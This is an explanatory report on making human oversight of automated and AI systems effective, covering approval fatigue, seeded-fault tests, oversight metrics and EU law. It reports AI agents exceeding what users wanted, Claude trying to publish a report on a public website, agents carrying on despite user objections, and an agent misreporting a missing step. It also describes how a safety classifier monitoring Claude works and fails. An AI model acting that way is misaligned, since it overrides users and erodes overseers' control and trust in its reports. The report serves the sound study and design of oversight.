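An experienced operator changes a plant's temperature smoothly with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct repeatedly. Bainbridge points out that such skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching an automated plant may perform like a beginner when she takes over. She usually has to take over because something has gone wrong, which is when the job needs more skill than normal.

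A supervisor who has to step in also needs to know what the plant is doing at that moment. Bainbridge notes that operators of manually controlled plants may arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A supervisor who has to act within a minute can't do this, so she has to decide with very little information.

A more reliable system gives its supervisors less practice and tends to leave them the hard cases. Bainbridge therefore suggested that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training. An organisation may not notice the problem for years, because the first supervisors of an automated plant are often its former operators, who still have skills that their successors may never acquire.

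### Approving commands in Claude Code

Users of the coding agent Claude Code approved 97 per cent of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That doesn't prove they were careless, because most commands are harmless. If 2 per cent of requests deserved a refusal, a user who judged every request correctly would approve 98 per cent.

The same announcement describes a more informative experiment. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one approval request changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, whatever the tester chose. Anthropic also gave these commands to the classifier that checks Claude's actions in auto mode.

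The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6 per cent), and the classifier blocked 937 (89 per cent). Anthropic also reports how often only one of them blocked a command, which makes it possible to work out the other cases:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

People did worst on the commands that the classifier missed, catching only 6 of 116, or about 5 per cent. Placing a tester behind the classifier would have raised the share of blocked commands only from 89 to just under 90 per cent.

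The testers also got worse as requests accumulated, blocking about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The classifier's performance did not change. Likely explanations include fading attention and a habit of approving that grows with each harmless request. Anthropic doesn't say how many testers were in each group, so it's hard to know how precise these figures are.

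Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these results to support a new default setting, so independent researchers should repeat the experiment. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so they may have been less careful than a developer whose company's database is at risk. Anthropic also doesn't report how many safe commands the testers and the classifier blocked in this study, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent.

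Anthropic also gives some evidence from real use. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and people who choose auto mode may do different work. The figures also depend on an AI model's grading of the harm.

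The classifier also makes mistakes, including its 116 misses. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, written when the feature was new, reports that the classifier missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be much higher or lower. The classifier also missed 5.7 per cent of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, but wrongly blocked only 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions.

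In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't necessarily agreed to overwriting the project's history. A careful user has an advantage in this judgement because she knows what she meant. Anthropic advises against using auto mode to replace careful human review of critical systems.

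### How experienced users supervise an agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions of experience let Claude act without any approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40 per cent. Interruptions also became more common, rising from about 5 per cent of turns among new users to about 9 per cent among more experienced ones. A turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the point where Claude stops.

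Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving every action to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary. The figures suggest that experienced users still pay some attention, which approval rates alone could not show.

Anthropic didn't count the errors that users missed, so its figures don't show whether experienced users catch a larger share of them. Suppose Claude makes 10 serious mistakes in 100 turns for new users, who interrupt it four times and catch a mistake each time. Experienced users set harder tasks, so Claude makes 30 mistakes in 100 turns, and they catch seven in the same way. They interrupt more often but catch 23 per cent of the mistakes instead of 40. Anthropic accepts that harder tasks may explain part of the increase in interruptions.

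Many interruptions also have little to do with safety. When Claude sorted a large sample, the most common reason, at 32 per cent, was to supply missing technical information or a correction. In 17 per cent, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 per cent the user had already got enough help. People can test software before they release it, which Anthropic says makes it unusually easy to supervise, but a lender can't test a loan in the same way.

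### Call screeners who overrode wrong scores

People can do much better than Anthropic's testers did. In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania gave the call screeners at its child-welfare hotline a tool that scored each case from 1 to 20 for risk. The screeners decided whether to send somebody to investigate, but they needed a superior's approval to skip an investigation if the tool put the case in the highest-risk group.

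Some of the tool's database queries wrongly returned zero, so a family with a long history of contact with the authorities could appear to have none. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) worked out what the scores should have been and compared them with the screeners' decisions. The data covered 11,802 calls from before and after the tool was introduced.

The screeners investigated about 45 per cent of cases both before and after the tool arrived, but their choices followed the risk scores more closely afterwards. But they didn't follow wrong scores blindly. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose score was too low and around 30 per cent of the others. Social workers who then visited the families accepted more than half of the underestimated cases for services, compared with 15 per cent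 of the others. This suggests that the screeners had recognised real need.

They were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 57 per cent of the cases that the tool wrongly put in the highest-risk group, compared with 66 per cent of all cases displayed in that group. The need for approval may have discouraged them from disagreeing.

The screeners had information that the score left out. They heard the call and could open the county's records, which still held the correct history. They had also learned the job before the tool existed, so they knew how to interpret those records. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well, which is Bainbridge's worry about the successors of skilled operators. They also suggest that listing the tool's inputs might have helped screeners find the fault, but might equally have discouraged them from opening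 the original records.

The study looked back at past decisions, so it can't show which of these advantages mattered most. Many of the score errors were small. The screeners were also in the loop, because they decided whether each case went forward or closed. A supervisor on the loop who saw only scores and outcomes would not have had the call or a reason to open the records. The case supports giving supervisors an independent source of information and time to use it, and gives no reason to expect good results without them.

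### What organisations wrongly assume

Some supervisors fail because their organisation has made the job impossible. The EDPS lists 12 mistaken assumptions about human oversight and illustrates each with a case:

| Assumption | Case |
|---|---|
| The system will operate under the expected conditions | A Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky |
| The system will hand unusual cases to a person | Babylon Health's symptom checker failed to recognise signs of heart attacks |
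| Automation doesn't influence human judgement | Radiologists did worse when an AI tool's suggestions were wrong |
| A decision isn't automated if a person supervises it | Police in Durham often followed a tool's prediction of who would reoffend |
| Supervisors have the authority to decide | An advisory group had no power to change the algorithm that adjusted British exam grades in 2020 |
| People and machines work better together | Pilots struggled to override an automatic system on the Boeing 737 MAX, and two planes crashed |
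| Supervisors have the means to override | Polish job advisers had too much work, and some managers prohibited overrides |
| Transparency and explanations improve supervision | Clinicians chose worse treatments when wrong advice came with a simple explanation |
| Supervision makes up for a poor system | Many doctors lacked the time or knowledge to challenge unsafe advice from IBM's Watson for Oncology |
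| Supervisors know what to do | Judges and police in the Basque Country often lacked the training to interpret a risk score for partner violence |
| Supervisors are able to do it | A safety driver was watching television on her phone when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian |
| Supervisors want to prevent harm | Robodebt staff had targets that rewarded the number of debt notices |

The EDPS chose cases in which oversight failed, so the list can't be used to estimate how often it fails. The list is more useful as a set of questions to ask before a system goes into service. The answers may also show that a more attentive supervisor wouldn't help. For example, a Polish adviser whose manager had forbidden overrides couldn't have corrected the errors they recognised.

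Most discussions take the last assumption, that the supervisor has good intentions, for granted. The EDPS cites a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in which 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to be fair, and others from one that wasn't. The researchers found no tendency to follow the fair recommendations more than the unfair ones, and participants tended to put their company's interests above fairness. A company can't expect supervisors to correct a bias that serves the company's goals unless it makes clear that it wants them to.

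### How much to rely on supervisors

Green doubts that governments should rely on human oversight at all. He examined 41 policies and policy-related documents that call for it, and concluded that most research contradicts their assumption that people can correct an algorithm's errors. American judges, for example, often override recommendations to release defendants, and tend to be harsher on Black defendants than on white ones with the same risk score. Green argues that such policies do harm by making flawed systems look safe enough to use, and that an agency that doesn't trust an algorithm without supervision should improve it or stop using it.

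Oversight policies also shift blame. Detroit police arrested an innocent Black man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched his face. The police chief blamed sloppy investigators, although he had said the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green holds the chief and the suppliers more responsible than the officers, because they chose to introduce the system.

The study of the Allegheny screeners is a good reply to part of Green's argument. An algorithm can be useful on average and still lack information that a person has, so it isn't contradictory to use it and expect people to override it. Green mentions the study but considers it an exception. His criticism also covers only human judgement at the moment of each decision. It leaves open whether people can review samples, adjust cut-offs or set limits in advance, which are the kinds of supervision still possible when a system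 is fast.

Green proposes requiring agencies to publish evidence, before they use an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that the planned supervision works. The public would then have to approve its use. This would be slow, but it would put the burden of proof on the agency that wants to automate. He accepts mostly automated decisions, with people in a supervisory role, when the algorithm is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion.

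Mitchell and colleagues want to keep people involved and design AI agents around what supervisors need. They argue that supervising an agent wears down the attention and skill that supervision requires, yet developers mostly judge agents by speed and completed tasks. They add that this could get worse over time because developers often train AI systems on people's approval. If tired supervisors approve whatever reads smoothly, training may produce agents whose plans are even easier to approve without thinking.

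Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines by pointing out that a search engine gives people a page to read, while an agent asks them to authorise steps in a plan already under way. Experienced users of Claude Code do seem to have adapted their habits, but nobody has shown that they catch more errors. A more serious problem is that much of the evidence about agents comes from early studies and users' own reports. Mitchell and colleagues propose many measures but concede that users may dislike systems designed to prevent overreliance on AI.

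Others would leave routine checks to software, as Anthropic does with auto mode. In October 2026, the company announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its Claude apps. The best argument for this approach is that a classifier can read every action without getting tired. It caught more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did.

Bainbridge raised the main objection four decades ago, when she asked who would notice if the alarm system itself stopped working. People who rarely see a request also get less practice in judging one. Claude Code returns to manual approval after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session, so a user may have to step in only when something unusual is happening, after a long time without paying attention. Anthropic has reduced the risk of Claude persuading the classifier to make a mistake, because the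 classifier receives the user's messages and Claude's actions but not Claude's explanations.

These positions can be combined. On the present evidence, software should check frequent, routine steps, because people do this badly and get worse the longer they do it. People should handle questions on which they know something the system doesn't, such as what a user meant or what a caller said. Where supervisors have no such knowledge and mostly accept the system's recommendations, the EDPS advises organisations to treat the system as if it were operating on its own. Under Green's test, the organisation then has to show that the system is good enough without supervisors.

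### Remedies and the evidence for them

Asking reviewers to judge a case before they see the system's answer addresses automation bias directly. Green cites experiments in which this improved how people used an algorithm's suggestions. It also leaves a record of what the reviewer thought independently. But the reviewer has to do the whole task, so this method suits a random sample much better than a stream of 100,000 decisions a day. When the reviewer's answer differs from the system's, a second person should look at the case, because a reviewer who disagrees with a reliable system is often wrong.

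Deliberate friction makes people stop and think before they approve something, and its effect depends on how often they encounter it. Approval requests in Claude Code are an example, and users learned to click through them or turn them off. Anthropic reports that 62 per cent of users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. An organisation should therefore save friction for a few serious actions. Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking the supervisor before such actions what evidence would change her mind, which is harder to answer by reflex than a yes-or-no question.

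The organisation should also consider whether it makes accepting or rejecting the system's output harder. Allegheny County required approval to reject a high-risk label but not to accept one. That protects children if the label is right, but makes a wrong label harder to correct.

Reviewing plans instead of single steps looks promising because people seem to engage with plans. Claude Code's users rejected 39 per cent of plans but only 3 per cent of permission requests. Users can have an opinion about a plan, and they see far fewer plans than permission requests. However, a user may reject a plan because she prefers another approach, so the higher rejection rate doesn't show that people catch more of the dangerous errors this way.

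A plan also can't include everything an agent will do. When an upload to an internal drive failed at Anthropic, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public website instead. Nobody reviewing the original plan would have seen that step, and the classifier blocked it. People who approve plans therefore still need software to check the steps. A related idea from Mitchell and colleagues is batch review, where the agent finishes a logical unit of work and then shows all its changes together. This helps reviewers judge how the changes fit together, but it's safe only if the changes can still be undone.

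Rotation and breaks address fading attention. Mackworth's results support short watches, and the testers' decline after 50 requests suggests limiting the number of decisions as well as the hours. But Anthropic didn't test whether a break restores performance. Rotation also means that each new supervisor needs time to understand the current situation. If that takes 15 minutes and the supervisor then watches for 30, the organisation pays for 45 minutes of work to get 30 minutes of supervision. Short rotations therefore suit work with independent cases, such as reviewing payments, better than work that requires following a developing situation.

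Manual practice is the obvious way to preserve skills. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or train on a simulator if that is impractical. A lender could have its staff decide a few applications each week without seeing the score. The success of the Allegheny screeners, who had learned the job without the tool, fits this advice but doesn't prove it. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies. People who have only learned to follow instructions may not know what to do when the instructions don't fit.

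These remedies work only if supervisors have enough time and the authority to disagree. The EDPS recommends that organisations give supervisors enough time for each type of case and ensure they can override the system without fearing the consequences. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which people showed less automation bias when they had to answer for their decisions. But supervisors who have to answer only for their overrides have a good reason to agree with the system, so managers should ask them to justify some of their approvals too.

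## Measuring whether the supervision works

An organisation can give its supervisors breaks, training and authority without knowing whether they prevent any harm. To find out, it has to compare the harm that occurs under supervision with the harm that would occur without it. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by this outcome, and distinguish three increasingly demanding standards for achieving it:

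| Standard | What people have to do | A way to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Handover | Take over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence | Disconnect a test copy without warning and time how long staff need to run the task safely |
| Error detection | Recognise bad decisions and override them | Place known errors among real cases |
| Synergy | Do better with the system than either would alone | Compare the system alone, the person alone, and both together |

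Meeting one standard doesn't guarantee meeting the next. For example, hospital staff who can work on paper when their software crashes may still miss a wrong dose when it is running normally.

### Why a low override rate is ambiguous

Many organisations already know how often their supervisors override the system, but that rate doesn't measure the share of mistakes they catch. Suppose the staff who watch a shop's refund agent override 10 of its 10,000 decisions in a month, a rate of 0.1 per cent. They may have caught every mistake if the agent made only 10, but they caught at most 2 per cent if it made 500.

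Supervisors' confidence and activity are poor measures of whether supervision works. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent whose code was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly failed, and sometimes had a defect that passed the available checks. People readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident. This happened even when they had run checks, because the checks were too general to reveal the problem or they misread the results, and a log of their activity would still have made them look attentive.

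### Four measures

Four measures together are much more informative. Suppose a panel establishes the right answer for 1,000 refund decisions and finds that the agent got 50 wrong. The supervisor overrode 35 of those 50 and also 38 of the 950 correct decisions. She corrected the amount in 28 of the 35 and chose another wrong amount in the other seven.

| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
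| Detection rate | Wrong decisions she intervened in ÷ all wrong decisions | 35/50 = 70 per cent |
| False-intervention rate | Correct decisions she intervened in ÷ all correct decisions | 38/950 = 4 per cent |
| Correctness of overrides | Overrides that produced the right decision ÷ all overrides | 28/73 = 38 per cent |
| Time to intervention | Time from the first available sign of a fault until the intervention takes effect | Typically 4 minutes, but over 20 in one case in ten |

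After her work, 60 decisions are wrong, ten more than before: the 15 she missed, the seven she corrected badly and the 38 she spoiled. But if each of the agent's errors costs £500 and each spoiled decision costs £20, she has reduced the total harm from £25,000 to £11,760, even though a count of wrong decisions would make her look harmful.

An intervention can also come too late or fail. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies 695 incidents in which interaction between people and agents failed. In 60, people had no real opportunity to stop a visible failure before it took effect. In another 42, someone recognised the problem but couldn't regain control, most often because the agent carried on despite the user's objections. These incidents show that detection alone isn't enough, though a collection of incidents can't show how common such failures are.

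All four measures depend on knowing the right answer, which is easy for a duplicate refund and much harder for a decision about whom to interview. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) imagines a supplier that defines fairness by minimum selection rates for minority groups, and asks whether the employer's supervisors would have to accept that definition. An organisation should settle such questions before testing anyone, because otherwise it can later call almost any result correct.

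### Separating ability from readiness to intervene

A supervisor may catch few errors because she can't tell good decisions from bad ones, or because she can but wants a lot of evidence before stepping in. Better training or information could help in the first case, but in the second she may only need a clear instruction to act sooner.

Signal detection theory separates ability from readiness. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply the theory to human oversight. It uses two numbers:

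d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −½ × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

H is the detection rate and F is the false-intervention rate. Z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent about 1, 16 per cent about −1 and 2.3 per cent about −2. A higher d′ means the supervisor is better at telling good decisions from bad ones, and a higher c means she needs more evidence before she intervenes.

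| Supervisor | Detection rate | False-intervention rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 84 per cent | 16 per cent | 2.0 | 0 |
| Ben | 50 per cent | 2.3 per cent | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Carl | 84 per cent | 50 per cent | 1.0 | −0.5 |

Ana and Carl catch the same share of errors, but Carl also interferes with half of the good decisions. Ben catches far fewer errors than Ana, although he is just as good at recognising them.

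Whether Ana or Ben is more useful depends on what their mistakes cost. Suppose 100 of 10,000 decisions are wrong and each missed error costs £500, for a total of £50,000 without supervision. If each false intervention costs £5, the total falls to about £16,000 with Ana and £26,000 with Ben. If each false intervention costs £40, the total is about £34,000 with Ben and £71,000 with Ana, which is worse than having no supervisor.

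By the same calculation as the lender's cut-off, a supervisor should intervene when a decision has more than about a 1 per cent chance of being wrong if a false intervention costs £5, or more than about 7 per cent if it costs £40. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) also uses signal detection theory to find the threshold with the highest expected payoff. The formulas for d′ and c are approximate because they assume that the evidence from good and bad decisions follows bell curves of equal width.

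Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found that what a screen shows can change how much evidence people require for a decision without changing their overall accuracy. They asked 290 people whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. People who saw an AI recommendation accepted a theme on less evidence than people who worked unaided. People who could explore the evidence without seeing a recommendation required about as much as the unaided group, but took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 for those who saw only a recommendation. Knowing more about the task made people better at recognising themes but didn't affect how much evidence they required. The participants were members of the public solving puzzles, so the study is weak evidence about professionals.

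The same analysis works for software that supervises other software. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models check restaurant recommendations, some with planted errors. Evidence of each error was always visible, and the models together caught at least 99 per cent. But one model went from rejecting 58 per cent of the correct recommendations to 96 per cent as the accompanying account of how the recommendation was reached became more detailed. This model would have scored almost perfectly on a test that contained only errors.

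### How to run a seeded-fault test

Airports have long tested baggage screeners with seeded faults. Threat image projection adds stored X-ray images of guns, knives or bombs to the images of real luggage. It lets managers measure how many threats screeners find, and gives screeners feedback they would otherwise rarely get. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport found 88 per cent of the added threats. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they resume work.

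A bank could test the people who supervise its payments in a similar way:

1. **Choose realistic faults.** Past incidents and near misses are good sources. The faults should vary in difficulty, and some should trigger no alert. For an agent, they should include false beliefs as well as wrong actions. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) describes a coding agent that reported a missing setup step although it had already read the file containing that step.
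2. **Add known correct cases.** Without these, the bank can't measure false interventions.
3. **Hide the test cases.** They should look like ordinary payments and be rare. If a supervisor reviews 200 decisions a day and one in 100 contains a seeded fault, 50 faults take 25 working days. Ten faults a day would take only a week, but would probably make her unusually alert.
4. **Keep the faults from taking effect.** On the loop, a decision goes through when the supervisor does nothing, so the payment tool must block every test case automatically. The bank should also keep these cases out of its statistics and training data. If she freezes the whole queue, a colleague who knows about the test has to release the real payments.
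5. **Repeat the test late in shifts.** It should also cover nights and busy days.

What the bank tests depends on where it inserts the faults. If it puts them directly into the review queue, it learns only whether supervisors recognise faults that reach them. To learn how many faults the whole arrangement stops, it has to insert them before the detector. Suppose the detector flags 80 per cent of faults, and supervisors open 60 per cent of those alerts, recognise 70 per cent of the faults in the alerts they open, and stop 90 per cent of those in time. The whole arrangement then stops 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 30 per cent, of faults.

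### How much 50 faults can show

If a supervisor catches 35 of 50 seeded faults, her measured detection rate is 70 per cent. The 95 per cent interval runs from about 56 to 81 per cent, so she could be missing anywhere from a fifth to almost half of all faults. Even if she catches all 50, her true miss rate could be as high as about 6 per cent. If the system makes 100 errors a day, she could miss about six of them daily.

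Comparing catch rates requires even more faults. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 80 per cent at the start of a shift to 60 per cent at the end, a bank needs about 80 faults at each time. It can reach that number sooner by pooling several supervisors' results, but a supervisor who catches almost nothing may then go unnoticed in the average.

### Does the person add anything?

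The most direct test of synergy compares the system alone, the person alone, and both together on similar cases. The system's results are easy to obtain if the log records what the system decided before anyone intervened. To get the person's results, supervisors can decide a random sample of cases without seeing the system's answer.

The supervised system's decisions differ from those of the system alone only where the supervisor intervened, so a panel can compare the two by judging just those cases. The panel counts the wrong decisions she corrected and the right ones she made wrong, which were 28 and 38 in the refund example. This count doesn't measure how many errors she missed, so the organisation still needs the seeded faults.

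Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments that made all three measurements. They expressed the differences as Hedges' g, which is roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64). But they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone:

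| Experiments | Combination compared with the better of the two |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 (95 per cent interval −0.39 to −0.07) |
| Person better alone | +0.46 |
| AI better alone | −0.54 |
| Choosing between fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating content, such as text or images | +0.19, which could be due to chance |

In each of two tasks from one set of experiments, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time. People identified 81 per cent of bird images correctly on their own and 90 per cent with the AI's help. They correctly judged whether hotel reviews were real or fake only 55 per cent of the time on their own and 69 per cent with help, which was still less than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

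A later analysis of newer systems, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), reached a similar result. It used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.35). Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although the data can't show that the division of labour was the cause. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI alone, and the researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage of the automated analysis.

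These results should worry anyone who supervises a system that is better at the task than they are, but they don't settle whether on-the-loop oversight works. In more than 95 per cent of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. An on-the-loop supervisor leaves most decisions alone, and so has fewer chances to spoil good ones. The analyses also measured average performance, so a supervisor who slightly lowered accuracy but prevented a disaster would look like a failure. Because the results vary so much between experiments, an organisation needs to run the comparison on its own cases.

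### Can supervisors predict what a change will do?

Supervisors who can change a system's parameters need a further test. Gaube and colleagues suggest giving overseers tools that simulate the consequences of inaccurate outputs across many cases. A replay can serve as both such a tool and a test of the supervisor.

Before a lender replays past decisions with a proposed change, the supervisor writes down how many decisions she expects it to alter, in which direction and for whom. She might predict 300 extra refusals, mainly of first-time borrowers. If the replay shows 900, mainly of self-employed people, she has misunderstood the model or the applicants. The lender should record her predictions over several changes, because one accurate prediction could be luck.

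It can also show her 40 past applications, about half of which would get a different decision under the new setting, and ask her whether each decision would change. Someone who guesses has about a 4 per cent chance of getting 26 or more right. A supervisor who does no better than guessing shouldn't change that parameter on her own, especially in an emergency that leaves no time for a replay.

For a looser cut-off, which a replay can't judge, the lender should also compare her predictions with the results of a small trial.

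### What drills miss

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that much research on oversight consists of controlled studies with artificial tasks and indirect measures. Drills at work are more realistic, but supervisors may recognise the planted cases. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 images from an airport's own drill programme. The ratings suggested that 34 per cent of the images had a visible flaw or showed an unlikely situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65 per cent for images with loose items in a tray, but only 8 per cent for those with a bag. Screeners could learn to look for flawed images instead of weapons.

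Seeded faults also make errors more common than usual. People miss a larger share of threats when threats are rare, because they become less ready to report one. A short drill with many faults may therefore overestimate how well supervisors will do in an ordinary month. Airports partly avoid this by running their programme continuously, so threats always seem less rare. Supervisors may also try harder if they know a drill is under way, although most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command despite knowing they were being evaluated.

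The faults that nobody imagined are also missing from every drill. To estimate how many real errors supervisors overlook, an organisation can have two people independently review the same decisions. If one finds 40 errors, the other finds 30, and 24 are on both lists, the estimated total is:

40 × 30 ÷ 24 = 50

Together the two reviewers found 46 errors, so about four remain. This estimate assumes that the reviewers find errors independently. In practice, both will probably overlook the same difficult errors, so more than four are likely to remain.

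Testing of this kind takes time and expertise. A checklist is easier, but Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, warn that it can confirm that a stop button exists and that staff have had training without showing that oversight works. They suggest using both checklists and experiments, with experiments where a checklist leaves doubt, and note that nobody has settled how often to repeat the experiments. It makes sense to repeat them after a new version of the system, a redesigned screen or a change of staff. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a report on a 2025 seminar, recommend tracking long-term outcomes and comparing different ways of organising supervision.

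### When to withdraw autonomy

An organisation should decide before a test which results would make it reduce what the system may do alone. An airport can send a screener who fails for retraining while colleagues take over. If a supervisor on the loop fails and nobody replaces her, the system simply carries on without effective supervision. These results should therefore lead to less autonomy:

- The detection rate may be too low for the risk. If the organisation allowed the system to act because it expected supervisors to catch 60 per cent of errors, 35 out of 50 isn't enough, since the interval extends down to 56 per cent.
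- Interventions take effect after the harm, even if only on busy days.
- A rehearsal of stopping, handover or rollback fails.
- Supervisors miss a seeded fault that could have killed someone or bankrupted the company.
- Detection falls sharply late in shifts, in which case the system should do less during those hours until shorter shifts have solved the problem.
- Supervision doesn't reduce harm, and the system isn't safe enough to run without it.

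If the system is safe enough alone, the organisation can instead stop relying on the supervisor and use her time elsewhere.

A system's autonomy can be reduced without requiring a person to approve every decision. A supervisor who missed most faults while watching will probably miss many while approving, particularly if she now has more to read. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* also treats errors as possible when a human is directing the work, because the AI still contributes suggestions. It is often safer to lower the system's spending limit, remove its riskiest permissions or send it fewer cases, and then repeat the test under the new conditions.

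## What the law requires people to see and be able to change

Some organisations must have people supervise their systems in particular ways, because the law gives certain people a right to see or change something. In the EU, the AI Act mostly concerns the supervisor, data protection law concerns the person affected by a decision, and the Digital Services Act concerns the users of online platforms. More than one of these laws can apply to the same system. For example, an EU lender that refuses applicants automatically will have to explain refusals to applicants and equip its staff to oversee the model.

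### What the AI Act gives supervisors

The AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that rank job applicants, assess people's creditworthiness or decide who gets welfare benefits. Under Article 14, the provider, usually the company that developed the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

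- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or stop it in a safe state.

A supervisor on the loop can have all these abilities, so Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each decision. It allows her to disregard an output before it takes effect or reverse it afterwards. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a database, where two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum authorities.

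The list focuses on single outputs and on stopping the system. It doesn't include changing a threshold for later cases or reopening earlier ones. A loan officer could therefore have every ability on the list and still have to ask someone else to lower the threshold that produced a wrong refusal.

The Act divides the work between the provider and the deployer, which is the organisation that uses the system. The provider builds in oversight measures where technically feasible and identifies any that the deployer has to carry out. It also supplies instructions and designs the system to keep logs automatically. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A deployer could therefore break the law by forbidding staff to use an override button, even if the provider had supplied one that worked.

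Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk, and keep its logs for at least six months. A lender that kept its logs for only six months couldn't use them to reopen a full year of refusals.

Some systems in this report's examples fall outside these duties. The Act's entry on creditworthiness excludes systems that detect financial fraud, so a bank's fraud filter is not high-risk under that entry. A shop's refund agent probably isn't high-risk either.

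### When Article 14 applies

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Shortly before that date, the EU postponed them in an amendment known as the AI Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

- **2 December 2027** for stand-alone systems in listed fields, such as employment, education and access to essential services;
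- **2 August 2028** for AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

A system already on the market when the Act's requirements for it take effect generally has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, though systems for public authorities have their own deadline. Unfortunately, this could lead a company to put off redesigning a confusing supervisor's screen, in case the new design brings the whole system under the Act.

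Official guidance has so far concentrated on which systems are high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) deal with Article 6, which defines the category, and don't explain how to meet Article 14. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) lists further guidelines, but those concern risk management, quality management and the general requirements for high-risk systems. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting a technical standard on logging, transparency and human oversight. Once the Commission officially lists such a standard, authorities will presume that a provider who follows it complies. The practical effect of Article 14 will therefore depend largely on whether the standard requires providers to test supervisors or only to add on-screen features.

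Under the draft guidelines, adding a person to the process doesn't avoid these duties. The system's legal risk level stays the same because its purpose hasn't changed, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains. Hayes Solicitors' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidelines on High-Risk AI* gives the example of a tool that ranks job applications, which stays high-risk even if a manager approves the final choice.

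### Decisions without a person under the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, prohibits decisions based "solely" on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone, such as the refusal of a loan. Human involvement can therefore affect whether a decision is prohibited. Decisions are exempt if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

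Article 22 covers any automated processing of personal data, however simple, so it could apply to an averaging formula like the one behind Robodebt, which probably wouldn't count as AI under the AI Act.

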